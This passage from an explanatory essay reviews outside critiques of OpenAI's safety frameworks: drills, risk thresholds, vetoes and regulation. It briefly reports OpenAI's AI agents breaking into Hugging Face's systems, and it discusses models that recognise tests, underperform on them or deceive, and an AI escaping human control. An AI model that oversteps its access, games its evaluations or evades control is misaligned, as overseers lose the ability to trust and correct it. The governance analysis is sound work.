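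Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group calls for drills on a "recommended minimum yearly basis", and OpenAI's leadership has the final decision. This is slightly weaker than the commitment Wasil described, which was at least one drill a year. He wanted one a month, though he thought five a year might be enough at first. He argued that experience with emergencies would also help people handle dangers nobody had predicted.

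Wasil gave no evidence for either number, and monthly drills would take time from staff who also have real tests to run. But one drill a year is very few for a group whose members serve one-year terms. A member might take part in one drill and leave before using anything learned from it. Five a year would give each member several chances to improve and take much less staff time than twelve.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept the fast track but, contrary to Wasil's recommendation, announced that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. It called this a more durable approach. This testing is valuable and can reveal that a filter fails, but it serves a different purpose from a drill, which can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the model off.

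The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention drills either. OpenAI describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers how staff detect an incident, judge its severity, notify the right teams, contain the damage and investigate the cause. They may also review it afterwards and record what they learned. This is more developed than the beta's fast track, but a written plan doesn't show whether people can follow it under pressure. The 30-minute rule for alarms during training would be an obvious drill, because staff have to decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, whether to interrupt expensive work.

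Wasil also wanted governments to make emergency plans and hold drills, using OpenAI's as a template. He and his co-authors developed this idea later in 2024 in a paper on how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to create a biological threat. A company's drill covers only part of each scenario. For example, OpenAI can no longer restrict a model once a foreign actor has its weights, so most of the response falls to the government.

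### Recommendations to governments

Wasil ended his recommendations with the hope that OpenAI's Preparedness team, and similar teams elsewhere, would advise governments on how to regulate AI, and that companies would campaign "publicly and loudly" for strong rules. His examples were licensing and self-certification systems, either of which could require companies to share certain test results with the government.

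Some binding rules now exist, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework responds to two sets of them: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped, although the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

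The rules also make it harder for OpenAI to change its approach without disclosing it. OpenAI must document its risk assessments in reports on its models and report certain incidents to the authorities by set deadlines. It reviews the framework at least once a year and has committed to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. But OpenAI still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable in the process it describes. Under a licensing system, a public authority could make that judgement.

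After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson gave the company credit for holding the model back but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had already asked OpenAI in June to stagger access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6, customer by customer, because of security concerns. A request like this can slow a release, but it gives companies much less guidance than a published rule would about what they must do before the next one.

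OpenAI has since campaigned for more regulation, as Wasil hoped. In its proposals on democratic governance, OpenAI asked governments to set safety and security requirements for AI developers and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. It also supported government action to help slow development when safety falls behind. Testing by public institutions would give governments the kind of information Wasil wanted them to have. To act as a licensing authority, those institutions would also need the power to block a release.

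## How other outside critics judged such frameworks

Several other outside critics reviewed the beta framework soon after it appeared. Zach Stein-Perlman, the creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, posted notes on LessWrong the day the framework was published. Mowshowitz went through it section by section. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, sent OpenAI ten suggestions. They all welcomed much of the framework, and SaferAI preferred it to Anthropic's policy in several respects. But they all thought OpenAI had set its risk levels too high, so that a model could become very dangerous before any restriction applied.

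### Where the thresholds should be

Stein-Perlman at first said it was a good day for AI safety. He liked that OpenAI had decided in advance how test results would affect security, release and further development. The next day he took back most of this praise because of the framework's definitions of High and Critical. He thought a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, which would be a fatal flaw in such a framework. He invited counterarguments.

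One commenter noted that, outside the autonomy category, High seemed to mean about as much skill at causing harm as a human professional has, and Critical seemed to mean more than any human has. The commenter suggested OpenAI might have reasoned that the world already contains many skilled professionals and has survived them. This defence is weak because a company can run a great many copies of a model and sell their work to people who could never have hired an expert. The commenter saw this problem with persuasion, where OpenAI compared a High model to a "country-wide change agent". Few such people exist, and hiring one costs far more than the few cents it might take to run a model.

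Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to the Critical level, which was that OpenAI could count safeguards when deciding whether to continue development. He argued that by then a model with Critical abilities already exists, and it may be stolen or cause harm during training. He wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further training might plausibly take a model to Critical before counting safeguards, and to consider deleting any model that got there by accident.

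This rule would prevent more than OpenAI's, but it depends on forecasting what a model will be able to do, and Stein-Perlman found OpenAI's account of its forecasting short on detail. He pointed to a simpler precaution in Anthropic's policy, which was to design tests that give a warning at abilities slightly below those Anthropic worried about, leaving some room for error. He added that where a company sets the threshold matters more than whether it says it has a buffer.

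SaferAI proposed settling such disagreements by estimating how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. In its example, an employee leaks a model rated High, and a terrorist uses it to create a new biological threat that kills 1% of the world's population. OpenAI could estimate the chance of a leak from the records of similar companies and ask experts to estimate the rest.

As an invented example, suppose that a leak has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening, that a terrorist then has a 0.1% to 1% chance of succeeding, and that success would kill 1% of the world's 8 billion people. The expected death toll would be between 80 and 8,000, which is too wide a range to set a threshold by itself. SaferAI accepted that the first estimates would be very rough, and expected them to improve with practice, as they had in the nuclear industry. Even a rough estimate would let outsiders dispute a particular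 assumption, whereas the beta framework gave them only a description of an ability and a label.

Wasil asked OpenAI to reconsider only one threshold, the High level for autonomy. This more modest request fitted his aim of suggesting changes the company might actually make. But if the other critics were right, it left a large gap, because his proposals on safeguards and security mostly apply once a model reaches High or Critical. They would do little about a dangerous model that OpenAI had rated Medium.

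### Who can stop a model, and where the rules apply

Mowshowitz went further than Wasil on vetoes. He wanted the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board all to sign off on a risky release or on continued development. He also wanted each of them to have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against it but not stop it.

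Four vetoes would produce more false alarms than two. Mowshowitz thought people could disagree without using their veto every time, and an unnecessary delay usually does much less harm than a catastrophe. But the leadership would still appoint the members of the advisory group. Mowshowitz and SaferAI wanted some of them to come from outside the company. SaferAI argued that outsiders would notice things employees missed. Outsiders would also have less to fear from the chief executive, so it would matter less that the leadership appointed them.

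Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI's release rules covered only external deployment, while Anthropic's policy counted internal use as deployment too. Wasil's worry about AI research inside the company comes from the same gap. Stein-Perlman also asked what would happen if OpenAI had to share a model with Microsoft, its main partner, and Microsoft could release it. In that case, even an excellent framework at OpenAI might not keep a dangerous model from the public.

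SaferAI wanted protections against model theft to start one risk level earlier than Wasil did. It wanted Medium models to be safe from everyone except state-sponsored thieves, and High models to be safe even from a state spending billions. Wasil had asked for protection against states only for Critical models and models rated High in autonomy. SaferAI's standard for High models is even harder to meet than his and no easier to verify.

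### Training a model to pass the tests

John Wentworth, commenting on Stein-Perlman's notes, asked what OpenAI's safeguards would be. If OpenAI just trained a model against the test suite until the bad behaviour stopped, he thought the framework would probably be worse than not pretending to have a safety plan. At the opposite extreme, OpenAI could refuse to continue until it understood every mechanistic detail of the behaviour, and then remove it by several methods, each understood well enough to expect it to work far beyond the original test. He would have considered that a clear improvement.

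Stein-Perlman answered a similar objection from another commenter. He agreed that following the letter of the framework would not be enough, but said some tests are hard to game. In his view, if skilled attackers try and fail to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards in place, that is good evidence that OpenAI can release it with those safeguards, even if they look improvised.

He was right that this differs from a fixed list of questions, because attackers can change their approach when it fails. But his answer works best for misuse, and is much less reassuring about a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, or one that causes trouble inside the company before release.

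SaferAI explained how the problem could arise even if nobody at OpenAI meant to cheat. If a model scores too high during training, OpenAI could go back to the last saved copy, change the mix of training data, and try again until the score falls, though each attempt may barely change the model's underlying abilities. This process favours models that do worse on the tests than they would in real use, and could even favour deceptive ones. A model might also end up just below the threshold in every category, which could make it more dangerous than a model that crosses only one.

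Some outside critics proposed more thorough methods. One commenter suggested removing relevant biology papers from the training data, though a more capable model might infer some of the missing information. SaferAI preferred predicting dangerous abilities before the main training run, so that OpenAI could build in safeguards from the start, but acknowledged that this still needed research.

The table summarises the four critics' positions.

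| Subject | Wasil | Mowshowitz | Stein-Perlman | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | High is too high for autonomy | Critical is generally too high, and so is High for autonomy | High and Critical are far too high in every category | Too high for most risks |
| Power to stop a model | Vetoes for two safety officials | Vetoes for all four bodies, and outside advisers | Welcomed the board's power to overrule | Welcomed the board's power, and wanted outside advisers |
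| Safeguards | Give examples of adequate and inadequate ones | Must do more than get the model past the tests | Say what evidence of alignment is enough | Explain the methods and avoid shallow changes |
| Theft of a High model | Non-state thieves must fail | Give security more emphasis now | Noted that details were mostly missing | Even states must fail |

Wasil paid more attention than the other critics to how policymakers would read the document, so his review was more useful on communication. The other reviews explained more fully how the framework might fail even if everyone followed it.

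### The Critical threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI has since moved one of the cybersecurity thresholds in the direction the critics wanted. One route to Critical concerns exploits for unknown flaws, which the beta framework required "across all software projects". Mowshowitz suggested changing "all" to "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of". OpenAI now refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

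OpenAI's wording is close to what Mowshowitz asked for. "Many" is a much lower threshold than "all", which almost no model could meet and no tester could check. But OpenAI also limited the test to hardened, critical systems. A model that could break into most ordinary software but not well-defended systems might be Critical under Mowshowitz's wording and not under OpenAI's.

He had also wanted the other route to Critical to require novel attacks on "many" hardened targets instead of "all hardened targets", the wording in his summary of the beta. OpenAI had written only "hardened targets", without "all", and has not changed this route.

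The new wording does not show that Mowshowitz influenced OpenAI. Stein-Perlman and SaferAI had also asked for lower thresholds, and OpenAI's own testers would have had good reason to replace a standard they could not measure.

The Critical definition has proved useful to people outside the company. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) set out the definition and OpenAI's promise to halt development. Because OpenAI had published both, the experts could argue that it may have crossed its own red lines. The High level for persuasion was too vague to support a similar argument.

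### Critiques that use a stated method

The early reviewers decided what to discuss as they read, while later critics chose a method in advance and applied it to the whole document, or to many companies' documents at once.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) asked what the 2025 version obliges OpenAI to do. They used affordance theory, which studies how the design of a thing makes some actions easier and others harder. They labelled the framework's rules for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee as demanding, requesting, encouraging, discouraging, refusing or allowing actions. In this theory, a sign asking visitors to report to reception is a request, while a locked door is a refusal. They also compared OpenAI's tracked categories with a list of 24 kinds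 of AI risk compiled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

They found many requests and no demands. OpenAI prioritised testing for risks in only three of the 24 categories. They applied "refuse", one of the two strongest labels, only to the rule that lets the leadership decide without the advisory group. Labelling the other rules as well shows that this one, which protects the chief executive's freedom to act, is the firmest they examined, though a careful reader could find the rule itself without any theory.

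Some of the other results are less convincing. The MIT list includes unfair discrimination and exposure to toxic content, which a framework about severe harm was not meant to cover. Coggins and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI tests for several such problems elsewhere. They also concluded that OpenAI "encourages" the release of Medium models, because the company had dropped that level from its rules. "Allows" seems a better label on their scale for something the rules no longer mention.

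Coggins and colleagues argued that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however strict its wording. Their title is accurate, but it would fit any company's framework, so it doesn't help distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from SaferAI scored 12 frameworks from OpenAI and other companies. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and explained every score in writing. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%.

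The one-point difference between the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, means little because it depends on giving four areas equal weight. OpenAI did better at identifying risks (32% to Anthropic's 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%). Anthropic did slightly better on safeguards and security (41% to 38%) and much better on governance (49% to 35%). The totals are low, but the criteria describe an ideal drawn from much older industries. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get only 54%.

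The individual scores are more informative. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory group, but only 50% for that group's ability to challenge management, because leadership can act without it. It received 0% for internal audit, which none of the early critics had made a main recommendation. A checklist is good for finding omissions like this, because people reading a document tend to focus on what it contains.

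Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI had dropped the beta framework's promise of continuing work to identify new kinds of risk, which SaferAI had praised at the time. No company in their comparison scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on emergency procedures, partly because it promised regular safety drills, which OpenAI had stopped prioritising.

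Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, and acknowledged that a company could score well by defining clear thresholds and setting them far too high. Their method therefore misses the problem that most worried the early critics. If Stein-Perlman was right that a model could kill everyone without being rated Critical, the scores would not reveal it. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to consider what a model just below the threshold could do.

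Two of the early critics read the 2025 version in the same way. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called it clearly better than the beta but "totally inadequate", especially against misaligned models. He welcomed its attention to the dangers of misaligned models inside the company, which he had found largely missing in 2023. But he objected that OpenAI had committed to little because it had not said how confident it must be that a safeguard works. Someone using a checklist could give credit for the listed safeguards and overlook how important this omission is.

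In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz stood by nearly all of his earlier analysis. His main new objection was that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats. Coggins and colleagues similarly pointed out that a danger can cause severe harm without being measurable. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it cannot set a test threshold for something it cannot measure. That is a good reason to leave such a danger out of the scoring, but not to ignore it when deciding whether to release a model.

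None of these reviews can establish whether OpenAI follows its rules. Outside evaluators such as METR (2026), a research organisation, have since examined OpenAI's practice as well as its documents. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines a checklist with expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies. The experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, OpenAI received a C+ and Anthropic a B-. Both had received a C+ in the previous *AI Safety Index* (2025), seven months earlier.

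These grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's scores, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. They are also hard to interpret, because the institute set no fixed weights within each area and kept individual grades confidential. Anthropic's grade rose even though reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause development, and outsiders cannot tell which improvements outweighed the weaker promise.

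The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. It also advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Wasil had proposed vetoes to limit that power two and a half years earlier.
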